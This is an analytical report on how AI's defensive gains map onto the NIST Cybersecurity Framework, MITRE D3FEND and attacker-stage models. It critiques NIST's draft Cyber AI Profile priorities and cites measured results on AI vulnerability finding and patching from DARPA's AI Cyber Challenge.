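# Mapping AI's Defensive Gains onto the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and MITRE D3FEND

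## The frameworks and the question they are meant to answer

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and MITRE D3FEND are public catalogues of cyber defence. The CSF, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists results that an organisation's security work should achieve. D3FEND, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists the technical means by which defenders stop, catch or remove intruders. The main catalogues of attackers' behaviour, Lockheed Martin's kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK, break an intrusion into stages. AI now helps both sides. Estimates of its help to attackers often follow the stages of an intrusion, while estimates of its help to defenders usually follow CSF functions or types of technique. Judging which side AI favours at a given stage therefore requires first matching the defensive categories to the stages of an intrusion.

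One defensive use of AI is triaging phishing reports. When an employee reports a suspicious email, it joins a queue that security analysts would otherwise read one by one. An AI tool scans each email's text, sender details, links and any attachments, and moves the emails it classifies as malicious to the top. In some set-ups, it can also delete copies from other employees' inboxes.

The closest CSF entry is probably RS.MA-02, "Incident reports are triaged and validated", under the Respond function (NIST, 2024). Choosing it is a judgement, since NIST does not mention phishing tools. The Detect function could also fit, because a reported email is at first only a suspicion, and DE.AE-02 covers analysing potentially adverse events before anyone has declared an incident. Protect could fit too, since *PR.PS 05.03*, a mapping from the MITRE-run Center for Threat-Informed Defense, puts tools that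 block malicious links in email under a Protect heading.

In D3FEND, the tool performs Message Analysis, which MITRE's *Message Analysis* defines as examining the content of emails or instant messages to detect unauthorised activity. If the tool also deletes messages, it performs another technique, Email Removal, which MITRE's *Evict* lists among the ways to remove an adversary from a network.

The tool obstructs the attacker around the stage called Delivery, when the malicious message reaches its target. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), a Lockheed Martin paper that first appeared in 2011, lists "vigilant user" as the means of detection at this stage. It also notes that when defenders detect an intrusion at one phase, they can assume the earlier phases have succeeded. Delivery is over for the employee who pressed the button, so the tool can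 only protect the other recipients, and only if someone or something acts on its verdict before they click.

All three descriptions are correct, but none implies the others. Suppose the tool cuts the wait in the queue from an hour to fifteen minutes, but the first victim clicks after five minutes. The attacker still gets in, even though the organisation triages its reports far better and the message analysis works as designed.

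### The CSF: results an organisation works towards

NIST divides the CSF into six functions, the functions into 22 categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories, each a specific outcome. The codes follow this hierarchy, so in DE.AE-02, DE stands for the Detect function and AE for the Adverse Event Analysis category. The subcategory numbers have gaps because NIST moved some subcategories when it revised the previous version.

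| Function | What the organisation achieves | Subcategories | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | A strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk, with oversight | 31 | Knowing its suppliers and ranking them by criticality (GV.SC-04) |
| Identify | An understanding of its assets and current risks | 21 | Keeping an inventory of software and services (ID.AM-02) |
| Protect | Safeguards in use | 22 | Making, protecting and testing backups (PR.DS-11) |
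| Detect | Discovery and analysis of possible attacks | 11 | Monitoring networks for adverse events (DE.CM-01) |
| Respond | Action on a detected incident | 13 | Containing the incident (RS.MI-01) |
| Recover | Restoration of affected assets and operations | 8 | Checking backups before restoring from them (RC.RP-03) |

Govern and Identify together contain 52 of the 106 outcomes, so about half of the CSF's outcomes concern work that never deals directly with an intruder. NIST warns that neither the size nor the order of the functions implies importance or sequence, so this count does not make Govern and Identify more important than Detect, which has 11 outcomes.

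NIST draws the CSF functions as a wheel, with Govern at the centre, and tells organisations to address them concurrently. Work under Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect should go on all the time, while Respond and Recover should always be ready and come into action when an incident occurs. The names from Identify to Recover read like a timeline, which tempts people to match them to the stages of an attack. There is some order within a single incident, since a team cannot respond to what it has not noticed, but it is the order of the defender's work. A team may detect an attacker who is still scanning the network from outside, or may do so months later when the data is already leaving, and the CSF function is Detect in both cases.

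The CSF also leaves open how an organisation should reach any outcome. An organisation can write a Current Profile, which records how far it achieves each outcome, and a Target Profile, which records the outcomes it is aiming for. An improvement from AI could appear as a change in the Current Profile, but organisations choose what information to put there, so two profiles might not use the same unit of measurement. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), written by NIST staff and colleagues at MITRE, begins to apply the CSF to AI.

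### D3FEND: how a countermeasure works

MITRE created D3FEND because security vendors tend to list the threats they claim their products stop but explain little about how the products stop them. *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project* says the aim is to describe how a capability addresses a threat "from an engineering perspective", and under what circumstances it would work. The US National Security Agency funded the research. MITRE's staff drew on the technical literature, including more than 500 countermeasure patents from 2001 to 2018. The original paper, Kaloroumakis and Smith's *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, describes the result as a knowledge graph, a database that stores both things and the relations between them.

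D3FEND groups its techniques under seven tactics, or aims a defender may have: Model, Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive, Evict, and Restore. MITRE keeps a page for each tactic with a definition and a list of its techniques.

| Tactic | The defender's aim | Techniques | A plain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Understand the systems, their users and their weak points | 27 | Listing every machine on the network |
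| Harden | Make exploitation more costly, generally before a system goes live | 55 | Requiring a second proof of identity at login |
| Detect | Spot an adversary's access or unauthorised activity | 90 | Opening an attachment in a sealed test environment to see what it does |
| Isolate | Put up barriers that limit further access | 57 | Moving a suspect file into quarantine |
| Deceive | Lure attackers into an environment the defender watches | 11 | Running a decoy server, or honeypot |
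| Evict | Remove the adversary from the network | 19 | Cancelling a stolen credential |
| Restore | Return the system to a better state | 12 | Reinstalling a saved disk image |

D3FEND's category names overlap with the CSF's, but their contents differ. Detect holds about a tenth of the CSF's outcomes and a third of D3FEND's 271 techniques, because a single outcome such as "monitor the network" covers dozens of engineering methods. D3FEND has no entry for a supplier contract or a board's decision about how much risk to accept, which the CSF covers under Govern. D3FEND labels also don't indicate quality, so a crude keyword filter and a frontier language model reading the same email both count as Message Analysis.

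### Attacker stages: the kill chain and ATT&CK

Hutchins and colleagues took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where it means a series of steps that fails if any one step fails. Their version for intrusions has seven phases, in order. A phishing attack of the kind they studied runs through them like this:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker collects staff email addresses from, say, a conference website.
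2. Weaponization: the attacker hides a remote-access program and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in a PDF.
3. Delivery: the attacker emails the PDF to the staff.
4. Exploitation: an employee opens it and the exploit runs the attacker's code.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, so that the attacker can return.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the attacker's server and awaits instructions.
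7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies data out, damages systems, or uses the machine as a stepping stone to others.

ATT&CK is more detailed. MITRE began it in 2013 to document how well-resourced intruders behaved in Windows networks, and drew mostly on public reports of real incidents. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe its tactics as the "why" of an attacker's action and its techniques as the "how". For example, copying credentials out of a computer's memory is a technique for the tactic of obtaining credentials. The version for business networks has 15 tactics. Going by MITRE's published matrix and this year's changes to it, they are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact.

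The two lists do not match one to one, because the last phase of the kill chain covers most of Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration and Impact. ATT&CK's tactics also have no fixed order, and MITRE notes that an intrusion may not include all of them, whereas an attacker in the kill chain has to complete every phase. "Stage" is therefore a convenient but slightly loose word for an ATT&CK tactic.

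ATT&CK also changes twice a year. The April 2026 release split a long-standing tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so an older estimate of AI's help with Defense Evasion no longer matches a single tactic. The October release added techniques that involve AI and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An estimate by stage therefore needs to include the ATT&CK version it is based on.

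### Uplift, gain and net balance

Attacker uplift is the change AI makes to an attacker's chance of success, cost or time at a stage, compared with the same attacker without AI. Defensive gain is the change AI makes to a defender's results, compared with the same defender using the tools it had before. For the phishing tool, these probably include a spam filter and some automatic rules, so comparing it with analysts who do everything by hand would overstate the gain.

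Net balance is the change in an attacker's results at a stage when both sides have AI, compared with when neither has it. Let R stand for one such result, for example the chance that a phishing campaign gets at least one employee to run the attacker's code. R takes a different value for each combination of attacker and defender:

- Attacker uplift = R(attacker with AI, defender without) − R(neither with AI)
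- Net balance = R(both with AI) − R(neither with AI)

With invented figures, suppose the chance is 10% when neither side has AI, 18% when only the attacker has it, and 12% when both do. The uplift is 8 percentage points and the net balance is 2, still in the attacker's favour. (If R were the attacker's cost or time, a rise would favour the defender.)

Defensive gain does not appear in these formulas because people usually measure it in the defender's units, such as hours of analysts' time or the share of malicious emails caught. Converting those measurements into a change in R is a separate step that requires evidence about how attackers fare. The 12% in the example describes a contest between two AI-equipped sides, so it cannot come from a study of only one side.

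The term "with AI" also needs a date and a description of the AI each side uses. Comparing an attacker who uses this month's best agent with a defender who uses a two-year-old classifier mostly measures which side upgraded first.

### Who would use a balance for each stage

Security managers would use the mapping to decide where to spend. Hutchins and colleagues already plan investment this way, without AI. They chart the seven phases against six things a defender can do (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) in a table and look for empty cells. At the exploitation phase, for instance, software on the machine can detect the exploit, a patch can deny it, and a memory protection called data execution prevention can disrupt it.

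Three intrusion attempts over seven months by one group of attackers illustrate the benefit. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, then examined the failed attempt and found an exploit they had no defence against. In March the attackers reused the exploit but changed how they packaged and delivered it, and got past the detection that had worked before. By June the defenders had detection and blocking in place from weaponization to command and control. All three attempts failed, so a count of successes would have shown three equal results and missed how exposed the defenders had been in between. AI adds a reason to redo such a table. If it has made delivery much easier for attackers but installation hardly easier, further spending should probably not be split equally between defending against the two.

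AI developers would use this mapping to help decide whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. It also reports growing evidence of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks. Cyber capabilities complicate release decisions because defenders can often use the same model for the same task as attackers. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps an intruder look for a way in, but it also helps the software's maker fix the flaws first. Writing persuasive phishing emails has a much less obvious defensive use. A developer might reasonably restrict one of these abilities and release the other, but would need separate estimates for each.

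A single verdict on whether AI favours attackers or defenders is too coarse for either purpose. It also requires combining results across stages, which can't simply be added up. In the kill chain, one successful block stops the intrusion, so a defender who is far ahead at one unavoidable phase can tolerate being behind at several others. ATT&CK's tactics are easier to skip, and a lead at a stage the attacker can avoid is worth much less. A single verdict does have one advantage: victims care whether intrusions succeed, and no row in a stage-by-stage table shows that directly.

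### Why the frameworks resist joining

Attacker stages describe progress through one intrusion, CSF functions describe an organisation's work, most of which continues whether or not anyone is attacking, and D3FEND techniques describe engineering mechanisms, regardless of who runs them or when. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, encountered part of this mismatch when they applied cybersecurity frameworks to a different purpose, managing the risks of advanced AI systems. They found that a framework built on functions makes it hard to judge which threats an organisation has covered, and that one built on threats deals only with adversaries. They recommended using both as complements. Calculating a net balance requires more than that, because a figure from one kind of framework has to be interpretable in the other.

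Backups are an awkward case. When attackers encrypt a company's files for ransom, ATT&CK classifies the encryption under Impact. The CSF puts keeping backups under Protect and restoring from them under Recover, while D3FEND lists Restore File under Restore. Suppose an AI tool halves the time the company needs to restore its files. The attacker has already succeeded at Impact by then, so the tool doesn't change the chance of success at that stage, even though it may make the attack worth far less to the attacker.

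D3FEND may help connect CSF outcomes to attacker stages, because it links attacks and countermeasures through the digital artifacts that both act on, such as files, credentials and messages. For the phishing tool, the shared artifact is the email. An AI tool that checks suppliers' contracts for missing security terms is harder to place. It serves a CSF outcome, GV.SC-05, and may well prevent a breach two years later, but the intruder never touches the contract, and the gain doesn't clearly belong to any single attacker stage.

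## What existing maps of AI by CSF function record

Published maps of AI's help to defenders by CSF function record possible uses of AI, the number of studies on each use, the type of AI that suits a task, or how urgently an organisation should act. They don't record measured defensive gains, which a net balance requires. The maps can suggest where to look for such gains, but a long list of uses or a high priority doesn't show that AI helps a lot.

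### Early maps of uses and studies

In *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2021), Micah Musser and Ashton Garriott sorted the defensive uses of machine learning into prevention, detection, response and recovery, and active defence. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Their headings resemble CSF functions except for active defence, which includes deceiving attackers and is closer to D3FEND's Deceive tactic. They described what older methods already did, such as filtering spam, and what newer ones might add. They expected machine learning to bring defenders incremental improvements unless there were further breakthroughs.

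That forecast is too old to use now because it predates the language models and agents that defenders currently buy. But Musser and Garriott estimated how much difference AI would make, though only in words, and most later maps omit such an estimate.

Kaur, Gabrijelčič and Klobučar (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, reviewed the research literature systematically. Their search returned 2,395 studies. They kept 236 of these and sorted the uses of AI in them by CSF function. (NIST only added Govern in 2024, so they worked with the five older functions.)

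A review like this shows where researchers have published most. Many papers under one function could mean that AI works well there, or just that the data is easy to get. Labelled sets of network traffic have been public since the late 1990s, so a student can train an intrusion detector and publish its accuracy without access to a company's network. Companies have much less reason to publish the details of how they recovered from ransomware. Forty papers reporting high accuracy on the same old data set would also add forty to the count, even if together they amounted to one weak piece of evidence.

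### Matching types of agent to outcomes

A more recent map, *A Cybersecurity AI Agent Selection and Decision Support Framework* (2025), records which types of AI agent (software that pursues a goal with some independence) suit which outcomes in CSF 2.0. It distinguishes reactive agents, which respond directly to what they observe; cognitive agents, which reason and plan; learning agents, which improve with experience; and hybrids of these.

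The method has three steps:

1. Break the CSF functions down into specific tasks.
2. Work out which properties each task requires, such as quick reactions or the ability to adapt, and choose a type of agent that has them.
3. Set how independently the agent should act (assisted, augmented or fully autonomous), depending on how mature the organisation's security is.

By this logic, a reactive agent might be suited to blocking traffic from a known malicious address. Reconstructing how an intruder got in would require an agent that can reason about evidence from several systems.

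The validation is conceptual, based on an argument that the matches fit real constraints, and includes no measurements of agents at work. The framework could therefore help a buyer who has already decided to use an agent choose which design to consider. The buyer still wouldn't know whether the agent does the job better than the script it replaces, so suitability can't count as a defensive gain.

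### How NIST's draft profile works

Megas and colleagues go into much more detail in the draft Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released in December 2025. The draft has a row for each of the CSF's 106 subcategories and three main columns, which NIST calls Focus Areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems, for example from tampering with their training data.
- **Defend** is about using AI to improve security work, and about the problems this brings.
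- **Thwart** is about preparing for attackers who use AI.

These columns contain advice, so they can't be used to work out a net balance between defensive gain, under Defend, and attacker uplift, under Thwart. The row for RS.MA-02, the triage outcome that fits the phishing tool, is typical. Under Defend, the opportunity is that AI can help automate triage and recommend containment steps so that teams move faster, and the advice is to have humans review and validate the results. Under Secure, the advice is for organisations to set criteria for triaging incidents that involve AI. The Thwart entry mostly refers the reader back to Defend. The row doesn't show how much faster teams become, or whether attackers who use AI make triage harder.

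Each cell also has a proposed priority:

- 1 (High) marks the subcategories most critical to that Focus Area, which organisations should typically address soonest.
- 2 (Moderate) marks the ones to address next.
- 3 (Foundational) marks those that are generally important but may be less urgent.

Megas and colleagues call the rating "a subjective exercise", based on observations in the field, expert judgement, or both. They stress that a rating of 3 does not mean low priority, and that the ratings do not reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve.

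The Defend column has an extra field, "Sample Opportunities", which lists ways AI could help achieve the outcome and comes closest to recording a benefit. Megas and colleagues leave the field out of many rows because they don't expect every subcategory to have a use for AI.

They also decline to define AI. Their examples range from language models and agents to expert systems, search engines and anomaly detection. Defenders have used some of these for decades, so the baseline for measuring a defensive gain may already include AI. For example, the draft lists as an opportunity that AI can catch the misuse of credentials by flagging unusual logins. A company that bought such a detector ten years ago gains nothing from that use of AI until it replaces the detector with something better.

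### Why a high priority does not mean a large benefit

GV.OC-04, for example, is the outcome that an organisation understands and communicates the services that outsiders depend on or expect from it. Megas and colleagues rate it 1 under Defend but list no AI opportunity. They advise organisations to understand and communicate how their AI-based defences support those services.

This is sensible advice. If a hospital lets an AI tool block suspicious network traffic automatically, the ambulance service that sends the hospital patient records would want to know that a false alarm could cut the connection. But here the high priority reflects work that AI creates for the defender, which is closer to a drawback than a benefit.

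GV.OC-04 is not a rare exception. Counting the Defend column row by row gives these totals:

| Function | Subcategories | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | List an AI opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 12 (39%) |
| Identify | 21 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 (29%) |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 5 (23%) |
| Detect | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 (55%) |
| Respond | 13 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 (46%) |
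| Recover | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 (75%) |
| All | 106 | 28 | 43 | 35 | 41 (39%) |

(The count leaves out GV.OC-01, where the opportunities field only has a placeholder.)

Half of the 28 subcategories rated priority 1 list an opportunity, compared with 40% at priority 2 and 29% at priority 3, so priority and opportunity are only loosely related. The relationship doesn't hold across functions. Recover has the smallest share of subcategories rated 1 but the largest share with an opportunity, while Protect has the second-largest share rated 1 but the smallest share with an opportunity.

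The number of opportunities doesn't measure benefit either, because many entries repeat each other. Four of Recover's six entries repeat one sentence about how AI speeds up recovery by calculating which systems to restore first, tracking progress and drafting updates. Those four entries have priorities of 2, 1, 3 and 3, so the same use of AI appears at every priority level. Five of Detect's six entries contain nearly identical sentences about flagging anomalies and unusual patterns.

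A missing opportunity is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help. ID.RA-01, which covers identifying vulnerabilities, has a 1 and no opportunity, even though Megas and colleagues mention using AI to detect vulnerabilities in source code in their overview of the Defend column. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for Congress, also includes this use. Other rows list a use of AI in the wrong field. For PR.AA-06, on physical access, the draft lists using computer vision to spot intruders in data centres under considerations. Moving it to opportunities would raise Protect's total from five to six.

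### NIST's plan to drop the priorities

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Some of the people who commented found the priorities unclear. They asked for different terms, for another level, for an account of how NIST had arrived at the ratings, and for an explanation of what it means when one subcategory has different priorities in different columns. In NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session on 28 April, the agency put forward four options:

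1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for work that organisations should do before anything else.
3. Replace the priorities with a scale of how far AI changes the usual security considerations.
4. Have no priorities at all.

NIST preferred the fourth option, mostly for usability. The profile is for sectors with different priorities, such as healthcare and retail. An organisation that combines it with another CSF profile could face two conflicting sets of ratings. AI also changes so fast that the ratings might soon be out of date. And a security team asking for money could find that NIST had given the lowest rating to work that is critical in its own organisation. NIST pointed out that some of its profiles for particular technologies, including one for hybrid satellite networks, already omit priorities.

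NIST also explained that only the considerations, not the opportunities, affect a subcategory's priority under Defend, and that dropping the priorities would remove any confusion about this. The December draft was easy to misread because Megas and colleagues also wrote that the priorities suggest which capabilities will have "the greatest impact" on the challenges in each Focus Area. A reader could easily have taken this to mean that AI helps most where the rating is 1.

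NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) on usability, a second essay written for a session on 12 May, acknowledges that putting priorities, considerations, opportunities and references in the same cell makes it hard to compare items of the same kind. NIST proposed to publish a spreadsheet alongside the document, and preferred a version with one combined sheet and one sheet for each Focus Area. Separate columns would make it much easier to count opportunities or filter them by function, but they would not add measured effects, because the draft contains none.

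When NIST announced the December version, it planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. In June the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (the draft had "AI" instead of "SI"), still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", and no later draft appears to have come out by early December. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) seems to describe a separate document, about using AI for CSF analysis and reporting. The December 2025 priorities are therefore still the latest available, but anyone who cites them should add that NIST would prefer to remove them.

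### The Australian-led list of uses

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a simpler map, a guide to using AI for defence in large organisations and government. It lists uses of AI under Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, which have the same names as the CSF's functions but come from Australia's *Information security manual*. In August the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security agencies joined as co-authors of a new edition, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), which keeps the six functions.

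The May edition lists 37 uses:

| Function | Uses listed | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 5 | Finding inconsistencies in how business units evaluate risk |
| Identify | 6 | Linking several minor vulnerabilities into a possible attack path |
| Protect | 5 | Finding accounts with more access than they need |
| Detect | 6 | Spotting unexpected communication between services |
| Respond | 7 | Combining alerts and logs into an explanation of the incident |
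| Recover | 8 | Checking restored systems against a known baseline |

Recover has the longest list, which might suggest that AI helps most there. But two of its eight entries are about the organisation's own AI models: rolling them back after a compromise, and checking them before switching them on again. These are ways to recover an AI system rather than uses of AI in recovery. Without them, Recover has six uses and Respond has the longest list. (Detect also has entries about attacks on AI systems, so a strict count would shorten that list too.)

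The length of a list also depends on how finely it divides the work. The first entry under Detect, detecting security events and incidents with analysts validating the findings, covers nearly the whole function. Under Recover, analysing restoration pathways and generating recovery sequences are separate entries. Merging those two and splitting the Detect entry into five would change the ranking without any change in what AI can do.

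Even a consistent list would not show how large the gain is. One use of AI that prevented most break-ins would be worth more than eight that each took a few minutes off a restoration. The Australian Cyber Security Centre introduces each list with the words "AI may support organisations to", and gives no figures for how much. Its scenarios have no figures either. In one, a hypothetical security team uses AI to sort its alerts and responds to the worst threats more quickly, but the scenario doesn't give response times before and after.

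The shared function names can also be misleading. The Australian Cyber Security Centre puts scanning source code for vulnerabilities under Protect, but the CSF puts identifying vulnerabilities under Identify, as ID.RA-01. A researcher who merged the two maps by function name alone could count the same tool under both headings. Matching the uses to subcategories one at a time is safer.

The Centre sets a much higher standard of evidence in the appendices, which suggest questions for buyers to ask vendors. It advises buyers to ask which security outcomes the AI measurably improves, such as the average time to detect or respond to an incident, or the rate of false alarms. It also advises them to seek numbers from operational use and to ask which activities the AI improves compared with existing approaches that don't use AI. The Centre warns that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited tests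 are not enough to show that a tool will work well in a real environment. Good answers to these questions would provide most of the information missing from the lists of uses.

### Why ratings cannot be added or subtracted

Subtracting the ratings in NIST's draft is no substitute for such measurements. Each row has one number under Defend and another under Thwart. For PR.PS-02, which covers maintaining, replacing and removing software, the numbers are 3 and 1. The 3 is for keeping the organisation's AI software patched, and the 1 is for the urgency of dealing with code that attackers using AI could target. Neither number measures a gain for defenders or an uplift for attackers, so the difference doesn't show that attackers are two levels ahead.

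Better ratings would not solve the problem. If a panel of experts rated how much AI helps each side at a given task as low, medium or high, the ratings would be ordinal. They would rank the effects without showing how far apart they are, so the step from low to medium need not be the same size as the step from medium to high.

The table below compares two tasks. The last two columns replace the experts' ratings with invented effects on the attacker's chance of success. Low, medium and high stand for 1, 2 and 10 percentage points in one column, and for 1, 9 and 10 in the other. Both scales fit the ratings equally well.

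| Task | Help to attacker | Help to defender | Gap in levels | Gap if 1, 2, 10 | Gap if 1, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Medium | 1 | 8 points | 1 point |
| B | Medium | Low | 1 | 1 point | 8 points |

The attacker's lead, measured in rating levels, is the same at both tasks. With the first set of effects, the lead is eight times as large at task A as at task B, and with the second set the ratio is reversed. A security manager deciding which task to spend money on would get opposite answers from the two sets, and the ratings don't show which is right. The example also favors the ratings by assuming that "high" means the same thing for both sides. If the panel judged attackers by their chance of success and defenders by hours saved, even equal ratings would not cancel out.

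Adding ratings has the same flaw. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, a function with one high and one low rating scores 4, as does a function with two medium ratings. If the actual effects of low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 10 points, the first function totals 11 and the second 4. If they are 1, 9 and 10 points, the totals are 11 and 18. Averages have the same problem because an average is a total divided by a count.

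Ordinal ratings do support some comparisons. Counting is enough to show that NIST's draft gives a 1 under Defend to a larger share of Detect's outcomes than of Recover's. A ranking of averages can also be valid. By average priority under Defend, the functions run from Detect through Protect, Govern, Identify and Respond to Recover. This order never reverses, whatever numbers replace 1, 2 and 3, provided they stay in order, because each function has at least as large a share of 1s as the next, and at least as large a share of 1s and 2s combined. The ranking still can't show how much more urgent one function is than another.

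A panel could make its ratings more useful by attaching a numeric range to each level. If "medium" meant saving 5 to 10 minutes per incident and "high" meant 10 to 20, a medium gain at one step and a high gain at the next would together save 15 to 30 minutes, as long as the steps happen one after the other. The panel would then be making rough measurements and would need evidence for the ranges.

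### What a usable cell should state

A usable cell names the task, the baseline, the users, and the outcome with its unit. It also states whether the figure shows capability in a test, an effect in use, or reduced harm. Here is an invented entry for the phishing tool, under RS.MA-02:

| Item | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting emails that employees report as suspicious | A reader might apply the figure to other triage, such as ranking alerts from servers |
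| Baseline | The same analysts with their spam filter and automatic rules | Part of the gain might come from tools the team already had |
| Users | Eight experienced analysts at a bank | A small firm with no analysts might expect the same result |
| Outcome and unit | Median wait from report to verdict: 60 minutes without AI, 15 with it | "75% better" could refer to speed, accuracy or cost |
| Kind of evidence | Effect in use | A reader might assume that fewer attacks succeeded |

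The entry should also give the date and the AI system, since a newer model could make the figure obsolete.

Few of the published entries come close to this. For DE.CM-01, on monitoring networks, Megas and colleagues write that AI spots unusual patterns "faster than humans and other automated tools". The entry includes a task and a vague baseline, but it doesn't identify the other tools, the people using them, the time saved or the source of the claim. The claim is a good reason to look for a study, but the cell should stay empty until someone finds one.

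The kind of evidence is the item most likely to cause trouble, because one tool can have a different figure for each kind. The phishing tool might show its capability in a test by catching 95 of 100 malicious emails in a prepared set. In use, it might still not shorten the analysts' wait, for example if they don't trust it and recheck every verdict. Reduced harm would mean that fewer employees run the attacker's code, or that the attacks cost the bank less. A shorter wait achieves neither if the first victim clicks before anyone has read the report. Similarly, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that finding vulnerabilities does not improve security by itself, because someone still has to decide which ones matter and fix them.

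It is more practical to record all three kinds of evidence, labelled and kept separate, than to accept only evidence of reduced harm. There is so little evidence of reduced harm that the map would be almost empty. Serious breaches are rare at any one organisation, so a study needs many organisations or many years to detect a difference. Organisations that buy AI tools also tend to spend more on security in general, which makes it hard to tell what the AI contributed.

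Some outcomes need a second figure beside them, because a single number could make a tool look better than it is. A triage tool can cut waiting times by dismissing emails too readily, so waiting times should be reported alongside the share of malicious emails that the tool wrongly cleared. A detector that catches more attacks may also raise more false alarms, which take up analysts' time.

In NIST's draft, a row without an opportunity could mean that AI has no role there, or that NIST listed the use in a different field or left it out. A map of measured gains should label its empty cells as "no study found", "studied, with no clear gain" or "AI does not apply". Only the second label is evidence about the size of the gain. A net balance should treat "no study found" as an unknown value, because entering zero would count missing research as evidence that AI doesn't help defenders.

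## Measured gains in finding and fixing weaknesses

Most of the measured evidence under Identify and Protect concerns software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker can exploit. AI now finds them much faster than people fix them. The best public counts track vulnerabilities only until a patch is released, so it is unknown how many of the fixes users have installed.

### From discovery to an installed fix

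wolfSSL is a cryptography library, a ready-made component that programmers build into other products, and billions of devices use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would let an attacker forge certificates, which browsers and other programs use to recognise a genuine website. With a forged certificate, a fake bank site would look real.

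Protecting users from a flaw like this takes seven steps. Matching those steps to CSF outcomes requires some judgement, because NIST lists no outcome for writing a patch.

| Step | What has to happen | Nearest CSF outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone, or a model, finds that the code accepts forged certificates | ID.RA-01, identifying, validating and recording vulnerabilities |
| Validation | A person reproduces the forgery and checks that the flaw is new | ID.RA-01 again |
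| Ranking | The library's maintainers decide how urgent it is | ID.RA-05, using risk to set priorities |
| Patch writing | A programmer or a model corrects the code | PR.PS-06, secure software development |
| Patch testing | The maintainers confirm that forgeries now fail and genuine certificates still work | PR.PS-06 again |
| Release | The maintainers publish a corrected version | PR.PS-06 again |
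| Installation | Device makers put the new version into their products, and owners update them | PR.PS-02, maintaining, replacing and removing software |

The path runs through several organisations, but a CSF profile describes only one. The maintainers can improve greatly at ID.RA-01 and PR.PS-06 without changing the profile of a hospital that uses their library. The hospital benefits when it reaches the last row, but it may first have to test the patch on its own equipment, which falls under ID.RA-07 (managing changes).

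The wolfSSL flaw has a patch. Anthropic's account doesn't extend to how many devices have received it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Teams built systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the August 2025 final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. The systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

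ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Those counts are 86% and 68% of the 63 planted. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 of 54 is 80%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* instead uses a base of 70 known flaws, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. Because the percentages depend on the base, the results are clearer when quoted with the counts.

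DARPA's slides define the widely quoted $152 as the cost of one successful task, which could be a patch, an input that proves a flaw exists, a correct verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. The latter figure is probably too high for a single system working alone, because seven teams were often solving the same problem.

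The size of the defensive gain depends on what the defender already had. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it fails, on the same flaws. Without a language model, it found 34 of the 63. The teams' systems found 22 that it missed, often because triggering the flaw required an input in a complicated format that random changes would almost never produce. For a defender who already fuzzes this code well, the gain was closer to 22 flaws than to 54. The test favored the fuzzer, though, because the researchers aimed it only at the parts of each program where it could reach a planted flaw.

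Patch quality was a bigger problem. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code, running on a model from February 2025, the inputs that triggered each flaw and asked it for patches. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Some patches capped the number of repetitions in an endless loop instead of fixing its cause. One patch for an image library prevented the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. The finalists had similar trouble. The winner, Team Atlanta, had a patch accuracy of 84%, but two other teams were below a third.

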